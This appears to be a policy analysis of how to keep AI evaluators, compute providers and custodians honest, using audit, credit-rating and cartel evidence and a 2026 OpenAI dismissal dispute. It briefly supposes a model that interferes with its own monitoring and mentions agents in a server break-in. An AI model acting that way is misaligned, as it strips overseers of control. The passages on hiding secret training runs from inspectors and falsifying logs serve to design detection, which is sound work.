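An insurer also has little reason to tell the public what it finds. It could raise the premium or demand a fix in private. If a model had already harmed people who didn't yet know the cause, a published report could lead to lawsuits that the insurer would have to pay for, so it would share the developer's interest in silence. A law that relied on insurers would therefore need to make them report serious findings to a regulator.

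## What other industries show about inspectors paid by the inspected

Nobody has measured how much a developer's choice of evaluator changes what the evaluator reports about an AI model. But factories, borrowers and listed companies have hired their own inspectors for decades, and economists have measured the effects. The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of the plants in a pollution inspection scheme and compared them with the rest.

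### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, samples the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator certified auditors and could strike them off for false reports, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required samples.

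Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They randomised the plants. Of 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 followed new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while 240 kept the old ones. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
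- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

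Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old rules. The auditors of those plants had no warning that anyone might check. The table gives approximate shares of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| Rules | According to the auditors | According to the repeat measurements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
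| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, especially of readings just below the limit. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors under the old rules reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, which was low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The repeat measurements found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Under the new rules, auditors still reported 39% of plants in that range, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

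Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Engineers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine.

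The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or ordered utilities cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was up to one and a half times the limit. More honest reporting didn't always lead to less pollution. False reports fell most for air pollutants, yet the researchers found no clear reduction in air pollution.

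Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines requiring auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### Four changes at once

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would work alone. Without repeat measurements, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract clients. And a randomly assigned auditor might still skip the samples if the fee didn't cover them.

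There is some evidence about which parts of the new rules made reporting more accurate. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. But all the auditors under the new rules became eligible for bonuses at the same time, so something else might have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old rules reported more accurately when engineers had recently rechecked one of their plants.

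There is no similar clue about random assignment or central payment. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in many industries, cites the experiment as evidence that audits are more accurate when a common fund pays for them. That may be true, but the rechecks and bonuses could have caused much of the improvement. A law that changed who pays AI evaluators but didn't require retesting would copy only part of what succeeded in Gujarat.

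### Credit ratings

Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings until S&P also started charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The increase was confined to bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

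This doesn't prove that the ratings got worse, since S&P might have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default after they began charging issuers, compared with agencies that investors still paid. It concluded that the higher ratings were more informative.

Evidence from more recent loans is less favourable to the agencies. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower's rating falls, so that a downgrade typically costs the agency's client about $520,000 a year. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade was 0.67 percentage points lower per quarter, a 26% reduction. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. It persisted when commodity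 prices collapsed and everyone could see that the affected borrowers were in trouble, so borrowers hiding bad news can't fully explain it.

Moody's and S&P paid large settlements to the US government for inflating the ratings of mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis, and both renewed their commitment to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements changed how the agencies rated the loans in their study. The banks that made the loans partly protected themselves by charging higher interest. They also sold more of the most affected loans, often to investors who didn't take full account of the problem.

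### Company auditors after Enron

The American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as auditing. According to Raji and colleagues, many people think those fees, and Andersen's fear of losing the client, contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Similarly, private garages that tested car emissions were more likely to pass cars over the limit if they had more chances to sell the owners other services. But one study found that such opportunities did not affect the quality of expert reports for companies facing a takeover.

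Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the Act restricts the other services that auditors can sell them. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them. Until then, audit firms had reviewed one another's work. Laffont warned that this kind of mutual supervision could lead each side to be lenient with the other.

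*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) tests whether the board made investors trust company accounts more. If it did, a given earnings surprise should move a company's share price further. The board began limited inspections of the four largest audit firms in 2003 and full inspections of all large firms in 2004, then phased in inspections of smaller firms over three years. The study could therefore compare companies whose auditors the board had already inspected with companies whose auditors it had not yet reached.

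Under the new system, share prices of companies with large auditors responded almost 20% more strongly to earnings news than those of foreign companies listed in the United States. The response also rose for companies with small auditors, whose inspections overlapped little with the Act's other reforms. The increases were mostly in profitable companies. Gipper and colleagues measured what investors believed, which doesn't directly show that the accounts were more accurate. They also couldn't separate the effects of inspections, new standards and penalties, and didn't weigh the benefits against the costs.

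*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) found that foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States did better audits if the PCAOB was allowed to inspect them, whether or not their own country had an audit regulator. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) found that a foreign audit firm's first inspection also improved its audits of clients that weren't listed in the United States. The threat of inspection alone could not explain this. Perhaps inspectors find bad habits that affect a firm's work for all its clients.

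The board doesn't depend on any one audit firm for money, but the government can still weaken it. A levy on listed companies and brokers provides most of its funding, and the SEC approves its budget. The SEC cut this year's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026). *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026) reports that in June the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls. A board supervising AI evaluators could face similar pressure from a government that wanted faster AI development.

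### Compulsory rotation

Auditors who work with a client for years may become too friendly with it. Sarbanes-Oxley therefore requires audit firms to change the partner in charge of each audit periodically. The European Union went further in 2014 and required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. Companies can extend the limit to 20 years by putting the work out to tender, or to 24 if two firms audit them jointly, according to FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014).

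Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. But new auditors need time to learn how a company works. Raji and colleagues also cite a study that found few benefits from changing audit partners, although more companies corrected past accounts in the first two years after a change, which suggests some new partners noticed errors their predecessors had missed.

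Federsel (2024) found in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* that changing the whole firm gave a fresher look at the important parts of an audit in Europe, while a new partner within the same firm might have limited influence. He describes earlier research as inconclusive. The *Study on the Audit Directive* concluded that the European reforms made auditors more independent but didn't increase competition as intended. The four largest firms kept most of the market, and smaller firms were less likely to take on complex clients. Members of company audit committees told the researchers that rotation had improved quality, but this is weak evidence because those committees help choose the auditors.

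Gujarat already had a three-year limit on using the same audit firm before the experiment, and false reports were still common. Rotation may help a little, but it isn't enough if every auditor who might take over has the same reasons to be lenient.

### Applying the evidence to AI evaluators

The repeat measurements in Gujarat worked because two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. Some AI tests can be checked the same way. If an evaluator reports that a model broke into a test server in 12 of 200 attempts, a second evaluator using the same model, software and settings should get roughly the same result. AI tests are in one respect easier to recheck than smoke readings, because a saved model stays the same while a plant's emissions can change between visits.

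But the most dangerous abilities have no agreed test, so an evaluation's result depends partly on how skilfully the evaluator questions the model. If a second evaluator finds a dangerous ability that the first one missed, the first may have been dishonest, rushed or just less skilled.

The number of tests matters too. In the earlier example of a model that occasionally interferes with its monitoring, even an honest evaluator limited to 50 tasks would probably miss the behaviour. A regulator who knew only that a second evaluator had found it couldn't tell whether the first had lied.

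A regulator should therefore check how evaluators do their work as well as what they conclude. The American audit board does something closer to this, and companies there can still choose their auditors. Inspectors could look at an evaluator's test records, staff hours and computing bills. In Gujarat, fees too low to pay for the samples were a warning sign. An evaluator that claimed to have run 1,000 long tasks on a computing budget for 50 would deserve the same suspicion. But AI evaluators have few standards comparable to the detailed accounting standards that financial auditors follow, so inspectors would often have to judge whether a method was reasonable.

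Accuracy bonuses would be harder to copy in AI evaluation, because evaluators who earned more for matching a second evaluator's conclusions would have a reason to use the same methods as everyone else and leave out unusual findings. A regulator could safely pay bonuses for results that others can reproduce, such as the number of successful break-ins, but not for agreement about whether a model is deceptive.

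The number of evaluators also differs. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and they wanted more work than the researchers had to offer. With so many firms and hundreds of plants, the researchers could rank auditors by accuracy and spot the suspicious cluster of readings just below the limit. If frontier developers released 20 major models a year, rechecking 20% of them would give only four comparisons, too few to rank evaluators. But the regulator could afford to recheck all 20. At $2 million each, the rechecks would cost $40 million a year, about a ninth of the American audit board's budget.

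Rotating evaluators would work poorly in AI for the same reason. There are only a handful of qualified evaluators, so a developer would soon run out of new ones, and each would need time to learn the developer's systems. It would be better to keep the first evaluator and sometimes add a second, which would provide a fresh look without losing the first one's knowledge.

AI models also change much faster than factories do. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company adjusts a model or the software around it. They propose that each finding should list the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. Three fixed visits a year, as in Gujarat, wouldn't be enough. Credit ratings are also easier to check than AI evaluations, because borrowers eventually repay or default and researchers can compare those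 outcomes with the agencies' predictions. Evaluators of catastrophic AI risks shouldn't be scored that way, because it would mean waiting for enough catastrophes to happen.

The evidence on incentives transfers better because it doesn't depend on measuring the danger precisely. Gujarat's audit firms reported differently when the rules changed, so hiring well-intentioned people isn't a substitute for good rules. The rating agencies were most reluctant to downgrade their most profitable clients, and AI evaluators have only a few possible clients, all of them large. The agencies also carried on after their settlements, which suggests occasional penalties won't do much if the clients keep paying. Arthur Andersen's consulting work is a reason to be wary of an evaluator that also helps customers deploy the developer's models.

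About 30% of the plants in the Gujarat experiment filed no audit report in a given year, and the new rules didn't significantly change that share. Under the old rules, the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to file. Better rules for evaluators likewise wouldn't help find an undeclared model, which only computing records or an insider might reveal.

Someone also has to act on accurate reports. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants at least once, so the dirtiest plants had good reason to fear an honest auditor. Few of the arrangements now in force for AI would give developers the same reason to fear an honest evaluator.

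## Whether collusion between the parties can be detected

The repeat measurements in Gujarat exposed false reports because the engineers who took them had no part in the arrangement between plants and auditors. Detecting collusion in AI also depends on evidence that the colluding parties don't produce or store. The table sorts the evidence by who controls it.

| Who colludes | What they could falsify or withhold | Evidence they don't control | What could still stay hidden |
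|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and compute provider | Chip-hours, declared uses, network logs, power readings from inside the building | Chip sales, the electricity company's meters, satellite images, staff of both firms | A secret training run in a data centre that everyone knows about |
| Developer and evaluator | Test results, the version tested, the published report | A second evaluator, the provider's record of machine time spent on tests, users after release, staff | A dangerous ability in a model that only the developer uses |
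| Developer and custodian | The log of who unlocked the weights, the number of copies | Other keyholders, the provider's records, staff | A copy running on a few of the developer's own chips |
| Developer and all three | All of the above | Chip sales, the electricity company's meters, satellite images, a government evaluator, users, staff | Almost anything inside a declared data centre, until somebody talks |

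### What each group could hide

A developer and its cloud company could agree to report a secret training run as work for customers. They could make the invoices, billing system and declarations match, and the cloud company also runs any software that classifies the workloads. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists evidence that a government could collect without the suspect's help, including satellite and thermal images, energy use, customs data and large payments. The paper is about treaties between countries, but a national regulator would have an easier job because it could order the electricity company and the chip seller to hand over their records.

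This evidence works well for finding data centres. At the rate assumed earlier for compute accounting, training a model with 10^26 operations in a month takes about 39,000 chips. If each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site draws about 54 megawatts, about as much as 45,000 American homes use. An electricity company would notice a new customer of that size. Wasil and colleagues describe ways to hide such a site, including building underground, pumping the heat into a lake or putting the data centre inside a power station. Those precautions cost money and increase the number of people who know about the site.

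The same evidence is little help in working out what a known building is used for. Chips use a lot of power whether they are training a model or answering customers, so switching some of them from one to the other might hardly change the monthly bill. A developer that already has huge declared data centres would probably hide its secret run in one of them. If the developer says that 40 million chip-hours went on serving customers, a financial auditor could check whether its revenue roughly fits, though a developer that gives away a lot of free use could explain away a fairly large gap.

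If the developer colludes with its evaluator instead, a second evaluator could find what the first one left out, provided it gets the same version of the model. The compute provider's records could also show that the evaluator used too little machine time for the tests it reported. After release, thousands of users will also look for dangerous abilities, but they cannot do this for a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

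A custodian could help a developer by unlocking the weights without logging it. If opening the lock takes two keyholders, the developer has to corrupt both. Hardware that signed each log entry and sent it straight to a regulator would also help, because nobody could rewrite the log later. But once the colluding parties have an unencrypted copy, they can run it for a small team on so few chips that no meter or satellite would pick it up.

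If all three checkers join the collusion, the remaining physical evidence mostly shows how large the data centres are. A government evaluator can test only the models it knows about. In every row of the table, staff are the only source who might know what the colluding parties are doing and why.

### Why three checks can be worth one

If three independent checks each have a 30% chance of catching a fraud, there is a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) that all three miss it and a 66% chance that at least one catches it.

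Now suppose that all three checks rely on the same log, which contains evidence of the fraud in 30% of cases. Every check catches those same cases, so all three together still catch only 30%. If the colluding parties find out which log the checkers use and falsify it every time, the checks catch nothing.

To tell these situations apart, a regulator would have to find out where the data for each check came from, because each check's performance on its own would not show the difference. Chip-hour accounts, workload classification and network logs would usually all come from the compute provider's equipment. Adding even a hundred checks of the same log would not raise the share of frauds caught, but one check that used a different source and also caught 30% of frauds would raise it from 30% to 51%.

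Chip sales, electricity use and satellite images come from different parties, and a developer would struggle to fake all three. But they all measure the size of a site, so they could be accurate and still miss a secret run in a declared data centre.

### What detected frauds tell us

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest global survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers in 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal audits exposed 15%. External audits exposed only 2%, although outside firms were auditing the accounts of 83% of the victims. These audits aren't mainly meant to find fraud, so an outside examiner who was looking for it would probably detect more.

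Just under half of the cases involved more than one culprit. The median loss was $55,000 with one culprit, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. Losses were also higher when an employee colluded with a customer or supplier than with a colleague. ACFE suggests that people working together can get around controls more easily. It may also be that people form a group only when there is a lot to steal.

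A 1991 study of American price-fixing cases by Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard put a cartel's chance of being caught in a given year at no more than 13% to 17%. At 15% a year, a cartel would have a 44% chance of going undetected for five years. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews research on the conditions that make collusion easier: there are only a few parties, they deal with each other repeatedly, the stakes are high, newcomers can't easily enter and outside monitoring is weak. All five conditions hold for frontier AI developers and their checkers.

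All of these numbers come from detected cases. ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated recently, and counted it only if the investigation had finished and the examiner was reasonably sure who did it. The numbers leave out plots that nobody noticed and plots that somebody suspected but couldn't prove.

Counting only solved cases can badly understate the share of fraud committed by groups. If individuals and groups each commit 100 frauds, and investigators solve 50 of those by individuals and 10 of those by groups, groups make up only 17% of the solved cases despite committing half of the frauds. The figure for tips also covers only frauds that came to light. If 900 frauds stay secret for every 100 that come to light, and tips expose 43 of those 100, tips have exposed about 4% of all frauds. Tips could therefore be the best method available and still miss nearly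 all frauds.

Bryant and Eckard's estimate is an upper limit for the same reason, since cartels that never get caught may be better at hiding than those that do. For AI there isn't even a biased sample, because there is no publicly known case of a frontier developer colluding with its evaluator, compute provider or custodian to hide a dangerous model. This could mean that nobody has tried it or that any attempts have gone undetected.

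### Inspections and repeat tests

In the ACFE survey, organisations that ran surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000 and their frauds lasted eight months, compared with $149,000 and 16 months for those that didn't. Only 44% of the victim organisations ran surprise audits. Larger organisations are much more likely to run them and tend to have other controls too, so the audits may explain only part of the difference.

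Surprise inspections should suit data centres because inspectors cannot reconstruct unrecorded chip use afterwards. If a secret training run lasts 90 days and inspectors visit on four random days a year, there is a 68% chance that at least one visit would fall during the run. With 12 visits, the chance would be 97%. The inspectors would still have to recognise the run. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a developer with an hour's warning could pause the run and start something innocent. Inspectors would need to get in quickly, secure the logs before asking any questions, and keep their schedule from anyone who might sell it.

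A challenge inspection is one that somebody demands because of a specific suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed its members to demand them since 1997, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because asking for one amounts to a public accusation. An evaluator that relied on a developer's goodwill would be just as reluctant to ask. It would help if evaluators, custodians and compute providers could confidentially ask a regulator for an inspection, and if the regulator mixed these visits with its random ones so that the developer couldn't tell them apart.

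Repeat tests can show that there is a problem with an evaluator's report, but not always what caused it. Suppose the first evaluator reports no successful break-ins in 200 attempts, and a second team using the same model and settings succeeds in 12 out of 200. If the true success rate is 6%, the first evaluator had about a four in a million chance of seeing none. The regulator could rule out bad luck, then ask for the first evaluator's logs to find out whether it had received a different version, made a technical mistake or lied. If the behaviour being tested for is much rarer, an honest evaluator could easily see no cases of it in 200 attempts.

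Competition authorities also use software to screen bids for suspicious patterns. This works best with large numbers of contracts to compare, but there are too few evaluations of frontier models for the same approach to work.

### Separate declarations and false statements

A regulator can ask a developer and its compute provider for separate accounts of the same month and compare them. This catches a developer that lies without the provider's help, but it catches two parties who have agreed on the numbers only if the regulator asks about things they didn't think to agree on, such as when chips failed, which jobs were interrupted and who was on duty. The two could easily agree on a total of 40 million chip-hours, but they would find it harder to invent a month of matching breakdowns.

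Firms bidding for public contracts sometimes have to certify in writing that they haven't consulted their competitors. Idowu and colleagues point out that the certificate doesn't stop firms from talking, but makes prosecution easier. An evaluator and a developer could similarly certify that they have disclosed every payment, job offer and agreement between them. A prosecutor would then only have to prove that they had hidden a job offer, not that the offer had changed the evaluator's report.

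Fines as small as California's would do little to deter a frontier developer. Penalties for individuals may work better because a company can't serve an executive's prison sentence. When two Australian waste companies fixed prices, the court fined the firms, gave their former chief executives criminal sentences and banned them from managing companies for five years. Jayapal's proposal that executives certify their company's compliance under penalty of perjury would also expose individuals to punishment.

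### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and many other places offer immunity to the first cartel member to confess. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided its entire fine of around €1.2 billion, according to Idowu and colleagues. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got reductions based on when and how much they cooperated.

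The earlier bribery example shows why this can break up a plot. A checker received a bribe that it valued at $50 million and faced a 10% chance of a $200 million penalty, so silence was worth $30 million to it. Under a leniency programme, the checker also has to worry that the developer will confess first. If it thinks that the chance of this is r, silence is worth

50 − 200r − 20(1 − r) = 30 − 180r

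in millions of dollars. This falls below zero once r is more than one in six, and the checker does better to give up the bribe and confess. The offer of immunity works by making the plotters distrust one another, even if neither of them has any intention of confessing.

The evidence from real cartels is encouraging but indirect. Nathan Miller (2009) found that discoveries of American cartels rose after the Justice Department introduced its modern leniency policy in 1993, then fell below their previous level. Miller's interpretation is that leniency exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. The remaining cartels may instead have become more careful, though Miller's interpretation seems more likely.

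For AI, leniency would probably work better on the checkers than on the developer. A truck maker that confesses can go on selling trucks, but a developer that admits hiding a dangerous ability may have to withdraw its most valuable product, whether or not it pays a fine. The checkers would know this and might conclude that the developer would never confess. They would then have no reason to hurry to confess first unless there were some outside threat of discovery.

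Leniency for companies also doesn't help with Google's own data centres, because the developer and the compute provider are the same company. Immunity for individual employees would cover that case. It would also help elsewhere, since the engineers who know most about a secret run may have broken the law by helping with it.

### How many people have to stay quiet

If each person who knows about a plot has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 10 people and 64% with 50. Wasil and colleagues note that plotters can respond by tightening secrecy and keeping the group small. A secret training run needs more people than a toned-down evaluation, so a whistleblower is more likely to reveal it.

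Governments can make collusion easier to detect by paying for information. The SEC gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. After three people revealed that Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money, the firm agreed in 2016 to a settlement of $415 million, and in 2018 the SEC awarded the three $83 million. The same percentages would achieve little under California's AI law, because the maximum penalty is $1 million, and 30% of that is probably less than many frontier researchers would lose by ending their careers.

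In ACFE's data, only 14% of the victims offered rewards to whistleblowers. Their median loss was $100,000, slightly less than the $108,000 for the rest, but their frauds came to light after eight months instead of 12. ACFE also reports that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely as others to submit a tip. It bases this on the fact that 71% of the employees who submitted tips had been trained, but 67% of the organisations trained their employees, so the training may have made little difference.

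Some insiders would talk if asked but would never contact a regulator, and their employer might also be monitoring their messages. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, which would give every employee a private conversation with an inspector. Nobody would stand out for having been interviewed, and a plotter who lied would have to be convincing each time.

### The OpenAI dismissals

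All of this assumes that employees believe they can safely talk to outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over that issue.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the agents' logs. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose "chain of thought" people couldn't read. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out as it solves a problem, and researchers use it to catch misbehaviour. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

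On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had been exchanging disappearing messages with an outside researcher on Signal, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated by Hindustan Times. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. OpenAI dismissed the three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

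OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it didn't dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement from the company's research leaders, who said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They added that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

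The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. He called the dismissals "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

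Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate. Its model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and disappearing messages made it impossible to check what its staff had told the person it suspected. But it hasn't publicly identified any information the three mishandled, and it is asking people to trust an investigation they can't see. The researchers can't prove their side either, partly because the messages that might clear them have disappeared. An independent reviewer with access to OpenAI's file could probably settle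 much of this.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI still signed up METR as one of four evaluators in November, but on narrower terms than it had promised.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to talk. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak to third parties. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really going on. If that fear cut each insider's chance of reporting a plot from 2% to 1%, the chance that at least one of 50 insiders reports it would fall from 64% to 39%. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers.

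Clear rules would help both sides. The researchers' letter, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has told its staff that they should share information with METR, except for certain categories such as model architectures. That is much clearer, but Balesni and Korbak were worried about new architectures, and an Anthropic researcher with the same worry couldn't take the details to METR.

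There is also a good reason to limit how developers' staff and evaluators communicate. A private chat with disappearing messages lets an employee report a plot safely, but an employee and an evaluator could also use it to arrange one. One solution would be for a third party, such as a regulator, to run the messaging system and keep records that the employer couldn't read but an investigator with good reason could.

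### Which disclosures the law protects

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. It protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or certain colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Private evaluators such as METR aren't on this list. CAISI appears to count as a federal authority because it is part of the Commerce Department, so an employee could be protected for telling a government tester something that they could be fired for telling METR.

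The law also covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. The safety researchers at OpenAI would probably have qualified. An engineer who noticed that thousands of chips were missing from the usual pool might not, and neither would a technician at the cloud company, though both are among the most likely to discover a secret training run. Other California laws protect employees generally when they report lawbreaking to the government or their superiors, but a dangerous training run may not break any law.

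A 2019 EU directive requires member states to provide safe reporting channels and protect people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends this to breaches of the Act. The official channels are run by public authorities, so telling a private evaluator wouldn't normally count as using one.

Securities law may help expose collusion, particularly now that Anthropic is a listed company. An employee who knew that a company had lied to its investors about its safety testing could tell the SEC and might receive a share of any penalty. The SEC's rules also bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting it. Securities law would cover a false statement in a share prospectus, but not a danger the company had never mentioned to investors.

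Legislators could close most of this gap by adding licensed evaluators to the list of people employees may tell. The FRONTIER Act would create the licences, so the law would have a clear definition to use. Developers would reasonably want evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential, and the government could revoke the licence of any that didn't. This wouldn't help if the evaluator were colluding too, so employees would still need a protected route to the government.
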